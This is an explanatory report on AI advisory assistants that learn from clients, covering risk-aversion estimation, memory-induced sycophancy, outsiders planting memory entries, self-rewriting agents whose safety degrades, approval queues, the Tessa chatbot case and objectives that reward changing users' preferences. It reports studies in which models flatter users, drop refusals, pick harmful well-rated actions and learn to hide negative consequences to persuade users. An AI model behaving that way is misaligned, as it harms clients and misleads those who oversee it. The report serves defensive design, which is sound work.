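Suppose the excess return μ − r is 5% and the volatility σ is 18%, so σ² is 0.0324. With γ = 4, the fraction in shares is 0.05/(4 × 0.0324), or about 39%. With γ = 2, it is about 77%. If the client has £200,000 saved, lowering γ from 4 to 2 moves about £77,000 from safe investments into shares and raises the volatility of her whole portfolio from about 7% to 14%. A 30% fall in share prices would then cost her about £46,000 instead of £23,000.

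A single wrong inference can therefore double her risk even though the model, the instructions and the rules have not changed. The effect is larger for clients who already have low risk aversion. Lowering γ from 4 to 3 raises the allocation to shares by 13 percentage points, and lowering it from 3 to 2 raises it by 26.

The formula has no term for her ability to bear losses, so the firm has to add that limit separately. If her income can support no more than 50% in shares, the suitability rules should cap w at 50% for any value of γ. The cap also limits the damage from a mistaken or manipulated risk score.

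The number also has to stay with its formula. Alsabah and colleagues write the penalty without the factor of ½, so a risk aversion of 2 on their scale means the same as 4 on the scale used here. If another program read a memory note of "risk aversion: 2" on the wrong scale, it could double the client's shares. A profile field can specify the scale.

### How often to ask about risk

Asking more often keeps the risk score up to date, but it also lets the latest market news into the answers. Capponi and colleagues built a mathematical model of this trade-off. The client's true risk aversion changes with her age, her personal circumstances and the state of the economy. The adviser can follow her age and the economy by itself, but it learns about her circumstances only when it asks. Recent returns distort her answer:

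reported γ = true γ × e^(−βm)

In this formula, m is how far the monthly return on shares has been above or below expectations, on average, since the adviser last asked, and β measures how strongly she reacts to markets. Suppose β is 4, her true γ is 4, and shares beat expectations by 10 percentage points in one month. If the adviser asks every month, she reports 2.7 at the end of that month, and the portfolio formula puts 58% of her savings in shares instead of the 39% it would for her true γ. If the same 10 points build up over a year and the adviser asks only at the end, m is 0.83 points, she reports 3.9, and the formula puts 40% in shares.

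Waiting has its own cost, because her circumstances may change between questions. For an adviser that asks every φ months, Capponi and colleagues approximate the average relative error in its estimate of her risk tolerance, 1/γ, as

√(2/π) × [(1 − q)βσ/√φ + q√(β²σ²/φ + s²)], with q = p(φ − 1)/2

Here σ is the monthly volatility of shares, p is the monthly chance that her circumstances change her risk aversion, and s is the typical size of such a change. The quantity q is roughly the chance that her last answer is out of date. The first term in the brackets is the error from market mood alone, which shrinks as the interval grows. The second term covers cases where her circumstances have also changed.

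With the paper's illustrative values (β = 4, a yearly volatility of 20%, p = 5% and s = 0.64), the error is about 18% if the adviser asks every month, 12% if it asks every four months, and 18% if it asks once a year. The best interval is four months for this client and two months for one who reacts a quarter as strongly to markets. The values are assumptions, so a firm shouldn't copy these intervals, but it could estimate its own from the past portfolio changes of similar investors. Some firms already limit how often clients can change their risk score. Capponi and colleagues quote the US automated adviser Wealthfront, which allowed one change a month and encouraged people who attempted more than three in a year to try another manager.

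In the model, the adviser chooses when to ask. Capponi and colleagues expect the bias to be worse when market events trigger the conversation, because clients are then likely to get in touch after extreme returns. The retirement client, for example, wrote after a good year. The assistant can record her request with its date, leave her risk tolerance unchanged, and ask again at the next scheduled review. If she mentions a personal reason, such as an inheritance, the assistant should bring the review forward.

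A market fall distorts answers in the other direction. Capponi and colleagues simulated ten years of investing for a client who normally holds 60% in shares. The average total return was 88% when the client kept that share through recessions and 74% when the client cut it to 42% in each recession. In the worst 1% of cases, both strategies lost at least about 12%. The simulation assumes that shares offer higher expected returns in recessions, which a nervous client cannot confirm at the time. The researchers suggest encouraging clients to keep a fixed mix, but a firm that tries to change its clients' preferences also risks manipulating them.

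### Learning from choices and scores

An adviser can also learn from what a client chooses, without asking her to describe her attitude to risk. In Alsabah and colleagues' model, the adviser either invests on the client's behalf each month or asks her to pick a portfolio. It works out which risk aversion would make her choice the best one, and averages this figure over all her choices in similar market conditions. After n choices, the update is

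new estimate = old estimate + (latest figure − old estimate)/n

The tenth choice therefore moves the estimate by only a tenth of the difference, but a note in conversation memory can replace everything the assistant had assumed.

Each question takes the client time, which the researchers valued at 0.08% of her investments by dividing an hour's pay at the median US income by an average account of $37,500. They simulated markets with low, medium and high volatility, and let the adviser ask five questions in each before investing on its own. Within two years, its yearly results were close to those of an adviser that had known her preferences from the start. Answering all fifteen questions would take time worth about 1.2% of her investments, or a smaller share if her account were larger.

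Good results did not require accurate knowledge of the client. In the simulation, each of her choices could differ from her true risk aversion by up to 3 points on a scale from 2.2 to 8.3. For a client in the middle of the scale, the average of five such choices is typically wrong by about 0.8, enough to move her allocation to shares from 41% to 35% or 48% in the medium-volatility market. This error barely lowers the model's measure of success, because a portfolio slightly off the best one scores almost as well. Under the researchers' worst-case formula, identifying her risk aversion to the nearest 0.1 with 95% confidence would require more than 20,000 choices.

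Averaging also works only if her mistakes cancel out. Alsabah and colleagues assume that she is right on average in each kind of market. But five choices made during the same boom could all be too bold, and then their average would be too. The firm should spread its questions over time and treat an estimate from a single good year as provisional.

Wang and Wong (2026), in *PreFER*, propose learning from scores instead. The client sees the potential gains and losses of one possible investment, with their probabilities, and scores how well it suits her before anyone knows how it will perform. She also says whether it is too cautious or too aggressive. Wang and Wong treat her score as the probability that she would accept the recommendation. If her scores are accurate, the adviser can calculate her risk aversion exactly. If they contain errors, the chance of an acceptable recommendation still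 approaches certainty as she scores more investments.

This result is theoretical and hasn't been tested on clients. The adviser can learn which way to move from a low score marked "too aggressive", but not from a thumbs-down. However, the method stops when the client is satisfied, which is a weakness in regulated advice. After a good year she may be satisfied with a portfolio that her income can't support, so the limit on losses has to stay outside any part of the system that learns from her scores.

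### When memory increases sycophancy

All these methods learn one number by a fixed procedure. Free-text memory is not constrained in this way, and it can make an assistant too ready to agree with the client. *PersistBench* (2026), a test of long-term memory, defines memory-induced sycophancy as a stored belief or personal attribute inappropriately influencing an answer that should be neutral and factual. If the client asks whether shares could fall by a third before she retires, her past optimism should not affect the answer.

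The assistant still needs some of its memories. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) tests whether an agent ignores, constrains, updates or uses a memory as the situation requires, and advising the retirement client requires all four. The assistant should use her planned retirement date, update her pension figure, and constrain her wish for more risk by her ability to bear losses. It should ignore her optimism when she asks what markets might do.

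Bensal and colleagues, who work at the AI company Writer, measured how often memory leads a model into error. They took 398 science and medical questions and 200 moral dilemmas, and generated conversations in which a simulated user expressed a mistaken view about each. They then gave a model either the full conversation or the notes that a memory system had extracted from it, followed by the question. An answer counted as sycophantic if the model had answered correctly without any history but now chose the option that the user's mistake suggested. GPT-5.2 gave these results:

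| What the model received | Sycophantic answers, science and medicine | Sycophantic answers, moral dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Full conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Mem0 notes | 3.5% | 41.2% |
| MemOS notes | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Zep notes | 3.7% | 18.1% |

The other four models also became more sycophantic with memory. On the moral dilemmas, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 1.6% with the full conversation to 40.2% with Mem0. Investment advice probably falls between the two kinds of question. A pension figure is right or wrong, but how much risk someone should take is partly a matter of judgement, and on that question the model has less firm knowledge to weigh against her stored opinion.

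Further tests pointed to extraction as the main cause. Mem0 kept mostly what the user had said and lost the assistant's replies. On moral dilemmas, its rate was 43.7% when the assistant had supported the user's mistake and 42.1% when the assistant had criticised it, so the criticism had almost no effect on later answers. With Zep, which kept more of the assistant's side, criticism reduced the rate from 24.8% to 15.7%. When the user accepted the correction, Mem0's rate fell to 6.9%. A client who withdraws a request for more risk after a warning therefore gives the firm valuable information, if the system stores the withdrawal.

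Memory helped when the user was right. On moral dilemmas that GPT-5.2 had first answered wrongly, it reached the right answer in 87% of cases when given Mem0 notes from a user with the correct view, compared with 72% when given the full conversation. On science and medicine the figures were 38% and 40%, so the notes had no advantage. The model follows stored statements whether they are true or false, so the firm has to check facts before storing them.

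The researchers also tried three remedies with Mem0. Warning that memories might be opinions or misconceptions reduced sycophancy on moral dilemmas from 41.0% to 26.5%, but slightly lowered accuracy on a separate test of remembering facts. Extracting notes from the assistant's replies as well as the user's messages reduced sycophancy to 20.3%, though the notes often attributed the assistant's correction to the user. Replacing the notes with a summary of both sides reduced sycophancy most, to 12.8%, and raised factual recall from 73.6% to 75.7%. The summaries had no way of reconciling new information with old, so their quality would probably decline over years of advice. An advisory firm can use summaries to remember conversations and the client's profile to store facts that change.

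*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) studied real users and found a less uniform pattern. In the study, 38 US students used a chatbot for two weeks, sending an average of 90 queries each. The researchers then gave five models ten personal dilemmas from an online forum whose readers had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. An answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the person had done anything wrong. Each model answered without history, with a student's full conversation history, and with a memory profile built from that history.

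Memory profiles raised the rate of sycophantic answers by 45 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT 4.1 Mini. The full history raised it by 12, 2 and 4 points for the same models. For Llama 4 Scout, the full history raised the rate by 25 points, and profiles caused no significant change. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change with either.

Part of the effect may not depend on what the assistant knows about the client. Conversations unrelated to the student still raised sycophancy by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout and 9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Jain and colleagues also suspect that the instruction to personalise that came with the memory profile had more effect than the profile's contents. If so, a firm could reduce sycophancy by telling the model to use the client's circumstances in its calculations without telling it to tailor its opinions to her.

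Both studies find that a distilled memory can be riskier than the conversation it came from. Neither tested investment advice, though, and models differed too much for a firm to assume that its own will behave like any of those tested. GPT-5.1 showed no effect, but Bensal and colleagues found a large one for GPT-5.2 on a different test, so a good result for one version doesn't show that the next is safe. A firm can compare its assistant's answers with and without the stored memory of a client to see whether a stored opinion changes a warning or a risk estimate.

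Sycophancy can also affect what the assistant writes into memory. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) describes a benchmark for personal agents that save a user's claim in a lasting profile or skill (a stored procedure the agent can reuse). An assistant that agrees once with a client that shares always recover has given one bad answer, but if it saves the claim as a fact about markets, it will start every later session from that error. The model should therefore be able to propose changes to the client profile but not make them, and the firm has to enforce this through write permissions in the software.

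### Entries planted by outsiders

Outsiders can also plant false memories about a client. Assistants read web pages, emails and documents for their users, and an outsider can write such material so that the assistant stores a false fact or a preference for a particular company. The entry may influence recommendations long afterwards, and the client may never learn that it exists. In an advisory system, a planted note that she trusts a certain fund provider would look much like something she had said herself.

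The firm can reduce this danger by recording the source of every entry and refusing to store instructions or preferences from outside material. A fact from an outside document, such as a pension statement the client uploaded, can remain a proposed entry until staff or the pension scheme confirm it. The client should be able to see and delete what the assistant remembers about her, and the software can alert staff when a new entry names a product or provider.

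These checks will miss some planted entries, so the firm should also limit what such an entry can do. If the recommendation draws only on confirmed profile fields and the approved product list, a false note can't add a fund to the list or raise the client's limit on shares, though it may still affect the assistant's explanation. Staff who find a planted entry can use the source records to locate others from the same place, delete them all, and recheck the advice the client received while they were stored.

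## Updating the shared documents and instructions that the assistant works from

A false entry in the assistant's notes on one client affects only that client's advice, but the assistant also works from documents and instructions that it uses for every client. Software can rewrite these shared texts after any conversation, without retraining the model.

Shared text can learn from clients in several ways:

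- A conversation about an unusual pension scheme becomes a new entry in the document library.
- The system stores a well-received answer as a worked example for the model to imitate.
- After several thumbs-downs, software adds "keep warnings short" to the system instructions.
- The assistant saves a procedure, such as the steps for comparing two pension offers, and reuses it with other clients.

### Building a playbook from experience

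Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, describe a method called ACE that collects such lessons in a "playbook". The playbook is a list of short items, each holding one strategy, concept or common mistake. Every item has an identifier and counters that show how often it has helped or misled. ACE updates the list in four steps:

1. A language model, called the Generator, attempts a task with the playbook in its input and marks the items that helped or misled it.
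2. The Reflector, which can be the same model with different instructions, examines the attempt and its result and draws lessons from them.
3. The Curator turns the lessons into a few new or corrected items.
4. Ordinary code adds these to the playbook, updates the counters and removes near-duplicates.

In the retirement assistant, the Reflector might flag that an answer about shares ignored a client's guaranteed pension. The Curator would then add an item telling the model to ask about guaranteed income first, and the model would receive that item when the next client asked about shares.

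ACE makes small edits because a model that rewrites the whole text can erase most of it. In one test of an older method, Dynamic Cheatsheet, the accumulated notes had reached 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next rewrite, the model compressed the notes to 122 tokens and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent had scored with no notes. An advisory firm could lose its warnings about unusual pension schemes in the same way, without anyone deciding to delete them.

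The gains can be large. On AppWorld, a test in which agents complete everyday tasks by operating apps, ACE raised the average score from 42.4% to 59.4%. The score still reached 57.2% when the Reflector had no access to the correct answers, because the agent could detect whether its code had run. On a test of medical diagnosis, accuracy rose from 75.2% to 90.2% after ACE learned from 1,000 training cases.

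An investment adviser seldom gets such clear feedback. Zhang and colleagues also tested ACE on a task that assigns items in company financial reports to one of 139 categories. When the system updated its playbook after each question and never learned the correct answer, the results depended on the model and the method:

| Model | Accuracy with no playbook | With ACE | With Dynamic Cheatsheet |
|---|---|---|---|
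| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 70.7% | 67.3% | 68.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.6% | 70.5% | 55.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 73.5% | 75.2% | 70.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 62.5% | 63.6% | 59.0% |

Dynamic Cheatsheet made all four models worse. ACE slightly improved three of them and made the fourth worse. A firm therefore can't assume that learning without reliable feedback will improve its assistant.

The researchers also had the Reflector write deliberately harmful lessons. When it did so at one in every five steps, accuracy on the same task was 76.1%, compared with 78.3% with no harmful lessons. Accuracy fell below that of the unaided model only when every lesson was harmful. But this version of ACE learned its other lessons from correct answers. Average accuracy is also a poor measure of the harm from a single false entry, because that harm falls entirely on the clients who ask about that subject.

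A firm that has no correct answers to check advice against might use clients' ratings to measure success. An item that tells the assistant to warn about losses would then get a "harmful" mark each time a client disliked a warning, and the software might eventually remove the item. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) goes further than ACE by letting agents revise the procedure that writes the playbook, and reports training 13.6 times as fast as ACE. A compliance team would then have to review that procedure as well as the edits it makes.

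### How agents become less safe as they rewrite themselves

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tests what happens when agents update their own memory, tools and procedures. It calls an unintended change for the worse "misevolution". In one experiment, a coding agent summarised strategies from its past work over three rounds. The share of requests for harmful code that it refused fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, although its weights had not changed.

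Another experiment is closer to advice. The researchers wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of past actions and the feedback they had earned, and gave them to seven models. No model acted unsafely without the history, but when it was included, the models chose, in an average of 71.8% of cases, an action that had earned good feedback before but harmed the user or the business. In one medical case, the model told a user who had been shot to breathe deeply, because reassurance had worked before. The researchers designed the histories to elicit this behavior, so the rate isn't an estimate of how often an ordinary assistant would fail.

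They also simulated 100 rounds of customer service and tested the agent every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. Between rounds 50 and 60 it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and learned from this that refunds please customers. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes how agents store interactions that earned good feedback, retrieve them in similar cases, and gradually turn what worked under particular conditions into a general strategy. An advisory firm that tested its assistant each quarter could miss such a change for weeks.

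Tools and procedures also led to unsafe behaviour. Shao and colleagues tested agents built on eight models with 25 pairs of tasks. The agent could write a small program for the first task in each pair and reuse it for the second. On average, 65.5% of the second tasks ended unsafely, sometimes because the program was faulty and sometimes because the agent used a sound program without a necessary check. One agent made a tool that removed names and phone numbers from customer records, then used it on medical records, where it left ages and postcodes that could identify patients. In a separate test, software optimised a coding procedure for performance, and the resulting procedure generated three answers and combined them. The combining step favoured detailed answers, including harmful ones, and the refusal rate fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, although the procedure had looked harmless.

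Telling the models that memories were "for reference only" reduced unsafe choices in the 40 cases from 71.8% to 51.4% and raised the coding agent's refusals from 54.4% to 66.9%. Such an instruction is easy enough to add, but most of the problem remains.

Follow-up studies in 2026 suggest the cause is broader than bad ratings. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, let agents store experience only from harmless tasks. On a test of harmful requests to web-browsing agents, GPT-4o's rate of unsafe behaviour rose from 37% to 51%, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet's from 17% to 22%. When the researchers replaced the stored experience with extra instructions of the same length, the rates were 38% and 17%, so the longer input did not cause the increase. Agents mostly learn how to act from successful tasks, and seldom when to stop. A library of well-rated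 pension conversations would have the same bias, because most would end in a recommendation. The firm can add cases in which the right answer was to recommend nothing or call an adviser. It then has to check that the assistant still answers ordinary questions, since Zhao and colleagues found that stored refusals also made agents refuse harmless requests.

In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tracked how procedures that AI agents saved during one task affected later, harmless tasks. They tested 21 combinations of agents and learning methods, and deliberately included malicious tasks in the experience the agents learned from. All 21 saved unsafe procedures, and 15 carried the harm into a new session. The researchers then added one check when the agent saved a procedure and another when it retrieved one. The check at saving could delete or narrow the text but never add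 to it. Harmful outcomes in the new session fell from 21.3% to 4.0%. A firm should also check procedures at retrieval, because one that was safe for one client's pension may be wrong for another's.

### A false tax limit in the shared library

Most UK savers can pay up to £60,000 a year into pensions with tax relief, as long as they earn that much. Once someone starts drawing a flexible income from a personal pension pot, the limit for payments into such pots falls to £10,000. Suppose a client has done so. The assistant tells him that the limit is £60,000, and he replies, "That's wrong, it's £10,000." He is right, but the lower limit doesn't apply to most clients. The assistant agrees with him, and that night a program that collects lessons adds an entry to the library: "The annual limit on pension contributions is £10,000."

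The entry no longer identifies the speaker or describes his circumstances. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo et al., 2026) tested this kind of loss with seven models and seven sets of instructions for writing memories. In 48 of the 49 combinations, the system stored at least one claim as though its source had more authority than it did. For example, it stored a third party's report about a user as a fact she had stated herself.

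A week later, the 58-year-old client asks how much she can pay in to make up for her smaller pension. She earns £40,000 and has £25,000 to contribute, including tax relief. The assistant finds the new entry and tells her to stop at £10,000. This keeps £15,000 out of her pension that year, including £3,000 of tax relief at the basic rate of 20%. *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of effect unintentional cross-user contamination. If 40 clients a day ask about the limit and the firm finds the error after 30 days, 1,200 clients may have read the wrong figure.

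The model is unlikely to notice the mistake by itself. *MemDoctor* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers planted wrong values in an agent's memory. By the end of the conversation, 80% were still there, and 97% of the resulting wrong answers cited the false record as evidence. When the model reviewed its work without being told that the answer was wrong, it found no fault in two-thirds of these cases.

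Deleting the entry may not end the problem either. Suppose the system has saved the second client's conversation as a worked example of a good answer. A program that later looks for lessons could read the example and write the £10,000 limit again. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) calls this error reproduction and reports associations between earlier and later rules that are consistent with it. The paper proposes keeping only the records of past tasks, writing guidance afresh for each new task and discarding it afterwards. In all nine combinations of model and benchmark, this performed better than storing the rules. It suits regulated advice less well, because nobody can approve guidance that the system writes seconds before using it, and an error in the old records can still return. The firm has to trace what each faulty entry helped to produce, and delete or correct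 that too.

#### Where a source check stops the error

The firm can first limit which facts each source may establish. A client can tell the firm about his own income, but a tax limit should come from legislation or the tax authority. In Zhan and colleagues' full test, a model identified the message behind each memory, and ordinary code labelled the memory by the message's sender. Unauthorised actions fell from 16.9% to zero, while success on legitimate tasks stayed at about 40%. Their policy gave the user's own statements the most authority, which suits a client profile. For a tax limit, the firm needs a different policy, under which a client's statement can prompt the firm to check the figure but can never be the source for it.

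With this check in place, the program can't write the client's figure into the library, but it can open a query that compares his claim with the official rules. An editor would see that his correction is false as a general statement, but that both limits exist and the library should explain when each applies. She would also see that the assistant should have asked whether he had started drawing his pension.

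#### What the approval queue does

An approval queue holds each proposed change until a named person accepts, edits or rejects it, and the existing version stays in use until then. For a change to the tax limit, the reviewer needs to see the old and new wording, the official source and its date, the conversation that prompted the change (with personal details removed), and the assistant's answers to test questions before and after the edit. The questions should cover both a client who has started drawing her pension and one who hasn't.

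The right reviewer depends on the kind of text:

| Proposed change | What can justify it | Who approves it |
|---|---|---|
| Tax limit or product fact | Legislation, the tax authority or the product provider | An editor who knows the subject |
| Worked example | A qualified adviser's judgement of the full case | A second adviser, after staff remove personal details |
| System instruction | A stated problem, and tests that include warnings and referrals | Compliance review |
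| Saved procedure or tool | Tests in every situation where the assistant may use it | An engineer, then compliance review |

Automatic publication should be forbidden for all four. Software can still group similar complaints, find the official source and draft an edit. The people whose conversations supplied the lesson should also have a say in how it is used. *Who Remembers What?* (2026), which proposes a memory shared between users, says a real system would need to get users' consent and let them inspect and delete what it learned from them. The paper didn't evaluate these protections.

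A review queue works only if reviewers have time to read it. If a firm sends them hundreds of trivial edits a day, they will learn to approve edits without reading them. The firm can put changes to limits, warnings and instructions first, and occasionally add a proposal it knows is false to check whether reviewers catch it.

### Tessa

Reviewing shared text doesn't help if somebody changes the software that turns the text into answers. This happened to Tessa, a chatbot that the US National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) offered to the public. Researchers had written a fixed set of answers for Tessa to help prevent eating disorders, and experts had reviewed them. In a randomised trial with 700 women at high risk, Tessa with these answers reduced concerns about weight and shape.

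Cass, the company that ran Tessa, later added a question-and-answer feature that used generative AI, so the chatbot could give answers that no expert had written. Cass's chief executive said the change was part of the company's contract with NEDA, but NEDA said nobody had told it about the change and it would not have approved it.

In May 2023, as NEDA was preparing to close its helpline, the activist Sharon Maxwell tested Tessa and reported publicly that it had advised her to lose weight, count calories and weigh herself regularly. Such advice can be dangerous for someone with an eating disorder, and NEDA took the chatbot down soon afterwards. The trial's good results no longer applied to the product that the public was using.

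An approval queue for documents would not have caught this, because the new feature could answer outside Tessa's approved script without changing the script. An advisory firm needs a contract that requires its supplier to announce such changes and lets the firm refuse them. Bank regulators' guidance on suppliers also covers this matter. The firm should also run its release tests on a schedule so it can detect changes the supplier forgot to mention.

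### The cost of out-of-date content

If a firm froze its library in response to these cases, its assistant's advice would go out of date, because tax limits change and investment products close or change their charges. In April 2023 the annual limit on UK pension contributions rose from £40,000 to £60,000, and the lower limit for people drawing a flexible income rose from £4,000 to £10,000. An assistant still using a library from March 2023 would have told a high earner to contribute £20,000 less than she could, losing her £8,000 in tax relief at a 40% tax rate. Medical guidance changes too. In 2024 the US Preventive Services Task Force lowered the age at which it recommends that women begin regular breast-cancer screening from 50 to 40. A health assistant with a frozen library would still give 50 to the many women who ask.

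These errors are harder to notice than the false correction because nobody has edited anything. The entry was correct when an expert approved it, and it still has her name on it. An approval queue helps only if someone proposes a change. *AGL-1* (Sure, 2026), a model for governing AI inside companies, lists answers based on expired policies among the common failures and recommends that stored memory have versions, expiry dates and a way to undo changes. The paper is conceptual and offers no measurements, but these controls also suit a document library.

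Each entry should have an owner, a source and a date for its next review. An entry for a tax limit also needs the tax year, because a client may ask in April about last year's contributions. When the government announces a new limit in advance, an editor can prepare the entry, get it approved and set the date it takes effect.

The only change software can safely make without waiting for approval is to stop using an entry that has expired or no longer matches the official source. The assistant then says that it can't confirm the limit and passes the question to a human adviser. The client waits longer, but she doesn't act on a wrong figure. Clients' ratings must never trigger such a withdrawal. Staff also need a fast way to make urgent edits to the instructions, such as OpenAI's overnight rewrite of GPT-4o's instructions to limit its flattery. The firm can let one senior reviewer approve such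 an edit at once, then complete the full review within days.

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Constraint-Driven Context Engineering*, set out a procedure for human editing that they developed at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. They separate legal, professional and technical constraints from an institution's own working rules, and let only the institution's rules change during use. If a person reviewing the AI system's output finds an inconsistency, she adds a validated rule and runs the same case again. In their notation, K is the current set of institutional rules and k* is the new one:

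Kₜ₊₁ = Kₜ ∪ {k*}

In one of their cases, an audit office found inconsistencies in its assessment criteria through its work with an AI model, and the auditors refined the criteria. The retirement assistant could learn from its clients in a similar way. If an answer about contributions confused a client, an editor would clarify the entry and then put that client's question to the assistant again.

But the formula is incomplete because it only adds rules. An editor who adds the £60,000 limit without removing the £40,000 one leaves the assistant with two answers and no basis for choosing the right one. The legal rules also change, though more slowly than the office's own. A library update should replace the old entry with the new one in a single step and keep a dated copy of the old one for the firm's records.

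## Learning what the client needs and learning what moves the client

An approval queue controls what enters the library and the instructions, but not how software chooses between texts that reviewers have approved. Suppose the retirement assistant has two approved explanations of investment risk, one that opens with past gains and one that opens with past losses. If software shows each client the version that has most often led people like her to accept a recommendation, it can steer her towards shares without changing either text.

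An advisory system learns what suits a client and what persuades her from the same conversations. When she corrects her pension figure, the system learns how much she can afford to lose, and perhaps that she worries about her income. When she asks for more risk, it learns her preference, and the timing of the request suggests that recent gains sway her. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) accepts that a model that has learned a person's values, biases and emotional weak points could use them to manipulate that person. The paper also warns of "preference laundering", in which a system gradually shifts what people want towards its own objectives while appearing to serve their wishes. This warning is an argument, not an experimental result.

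The firm therefore has to restrict the objective as well as which components may learn. The objective is the quantity that training increases or that software uses to choose between versions.

### Two ways to raise a client's satisfaction

If the firm uses clients' ratings as a reward, the assistant can get a higher reward in two ways. It can recommend a portfolio that suits the client better, or its messages can change her preferences so that she is satisfied with a different portfolio. A training method that measures only the reward treats both alike.

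*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes this problem for software that recommends news articles. Such software can predict clicks more accurately by learning what its users like, or by changing its users until they are easier to predict. An incentive to change users is "hidden" if the software behaves as though the incentive did not exist. For example, a system that learns only from the immediate response to each message learns nothing from the later benefit of having changed somebody.

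Small changes in training can reveal a hidden incentive. Krueger and colleagues built a game in which cooperating lowered an agent's score by half a point immediately and raised it by a full point in the next round. They trained the agent to consider only the current round, so it should never have cooperated, and with ordinary training it almost never did. They then trained many agents in parallel and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. Under this training, agents often learned to cooperate, because those that had cooperated earlier had higher scores when the worst were replaced.

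An advisory firm makes a similar selection when it runs several versions of its assistant and keeps the one with the best ratings after three months. Each version may have learned only from single answers, but the comparison favours any version that has made its clients easier to please.

In a simulated news service, recommendations became accurate sooner with the same selection method, and users' interests drifted faster and further. The effect appeared only in systems that were more than 60% accurate, so a weak early version might pass a test that a stronger successor would fail. Krueger and colleagues also tried moving each learner between copies of the environment so that it could not benefit from its own earlier influence. This worked in the simple games but not in the news service, which they had built so that showing users a topic always increased their interest in it.

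### Removing the reward for changing the client

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes the more direct remedy of not counting any reward that a system gains by changing the person. It calls a part of the world "delicate" if its ideal value is hard to specify and deliberately influencing it could easily do harm. A client's risk tolerance is delicate in this sense because the firm cannot specify what it ought to be, and an assistant rewarded for changing it could seriously harm her.

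Let a be the assistant's strategy, Z(a) the client's risk tolerance after that strategy, and U her satisfaction. An ordinary objective scores the strategy as

U(a, Z(a))

The strategy appears twice because it affects her satisfaction both directly and through her tolerance. A path-specific objective counts only the direct effect. It replaces Z(a) with Z(ā), the tolerance she would have had after a default strategy ā, such as a neutral conversation:

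U(a, Z(ā))

Suppose the assistant can fit the portfolio to the client's stated risk tolerance, which gives a satisfaction score of 0.70. It can also persuade her to accept more risk first and then recommend more shares, which gives 0.80. The second strategy scores only 0.55 if we measure satisfaction against the tolerance she would have had after a neutral conversation. The first still scores 0.70, because it leaves her tolerance where a neutral conversation would have left it.

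| Strategy | Ordinary score | Path-specific score |
|---|---|---|
| Fit the portfolio to her stated tolerance | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Talk her into more risk, then recommend more shares | 0.80 | 0.55 |

Under the ordinary objective, persuasion scores 0.80, which is 0.10 more than the fitted portfolio. Of that 0.80, 0.25 comes from changing the client. The path-specific objective excludes this 0.25, so the fitted portfolio scores 0.15 more than persuasion.

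The method lets the assistant adapt when the client's preferences change, but the assistant gains nothing from causing the change. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts, when a person is standing on the shorter path beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path, for a reward of 10. An agent with a path-specific objective takes the long path, for a reward of 1, but if the person has ended up in the river anyway, it takes the short path. Similarly, if an inheritance makes the client more willing to take risks, the assistant can base its advice on her new tolerance.

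The researchers also tested their method in the simulated news service, where it slowed the drift in users' interests without meaningfully reducing accuracy and added less than 15% to training time. But even random recommendations changed users' interests somewhat. Removing the incentive to change people makes a system safe only if its side effects are also harmless, a condition the researchers call stability. A client's risk tolerance is probably not stable in this sense, since an ordinary conversation about last year's gains could raise it.

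### Estimating the change before release

To calculate a path-specific score, the firm has to estimate how a version of the assistant would change its clients and what they would have wanted otherwise. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) shows how a designer might do this before release. A model trained on records of what users were shown and what they chose inferred each user's changing preferences and simulated how those preferences would develop under a new recommender.

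The researchers then scored each recommendation in three ways, using the user's current preferences, her initial preferences, and the preferences she would have developed if the recommendations had been random. They added the three scores together. A recommender that engages people only by changing them does well on the first score and badly on the other two. The test used simulated users, whose true preferences the researchers knew:

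| Recommender | Engagement under current preferences | Sum of the three scores |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term, trained on engagement | 5.71 | 9.69 |
| Long-term, trained on engagement | 7.49 | 6.33 |
| Short-term, trained on all three scores | 6.20 | 12.90 |
| Long-term, trained on all three scores | 5.28 | 16.05 |

The long-term recommender trained on engagement had the highest engagement but the lowest total across the three scores. Training it on all three cut engagement by about 30% and raised the total. The higher total is less surprising, because the researchers trained the system to increase it.

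In practice, a firm would not know its clients' true preferences, so the researchers also trained both long-term systems using only their learned model of users. Measured against the true preferences, the system trained on all three scores still did much better, totaling 15.52 against the other's 3.36. But the learned model estimated the worse system's total at 7.17, more than double the true value. A firm could therefore rank two versions of its assistant correctly and still badly underestimate how far the worse one moves clients.

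The simulation was much simpler than real advice. Preferences lay along a single dimension, and the researchers deliberately made some of them more profitable for the recommender than others. An advisory firm also couldn't copy the random baseline, because randomly chosen investments would be unsuitable for many clients.

### Tests on language models

A language model has more ways to influence people than a recommender does, because it writes its own messages. Williams and colleagues ran experiments in which they trained models on simulated ratings. Some users were undecided about doing something harmful, such as starting to smoke. Those who went ahead had a good experience and gave better ratings later in the conversation. The trained model learned to leave out the negative consequences, and many more users went ahead.

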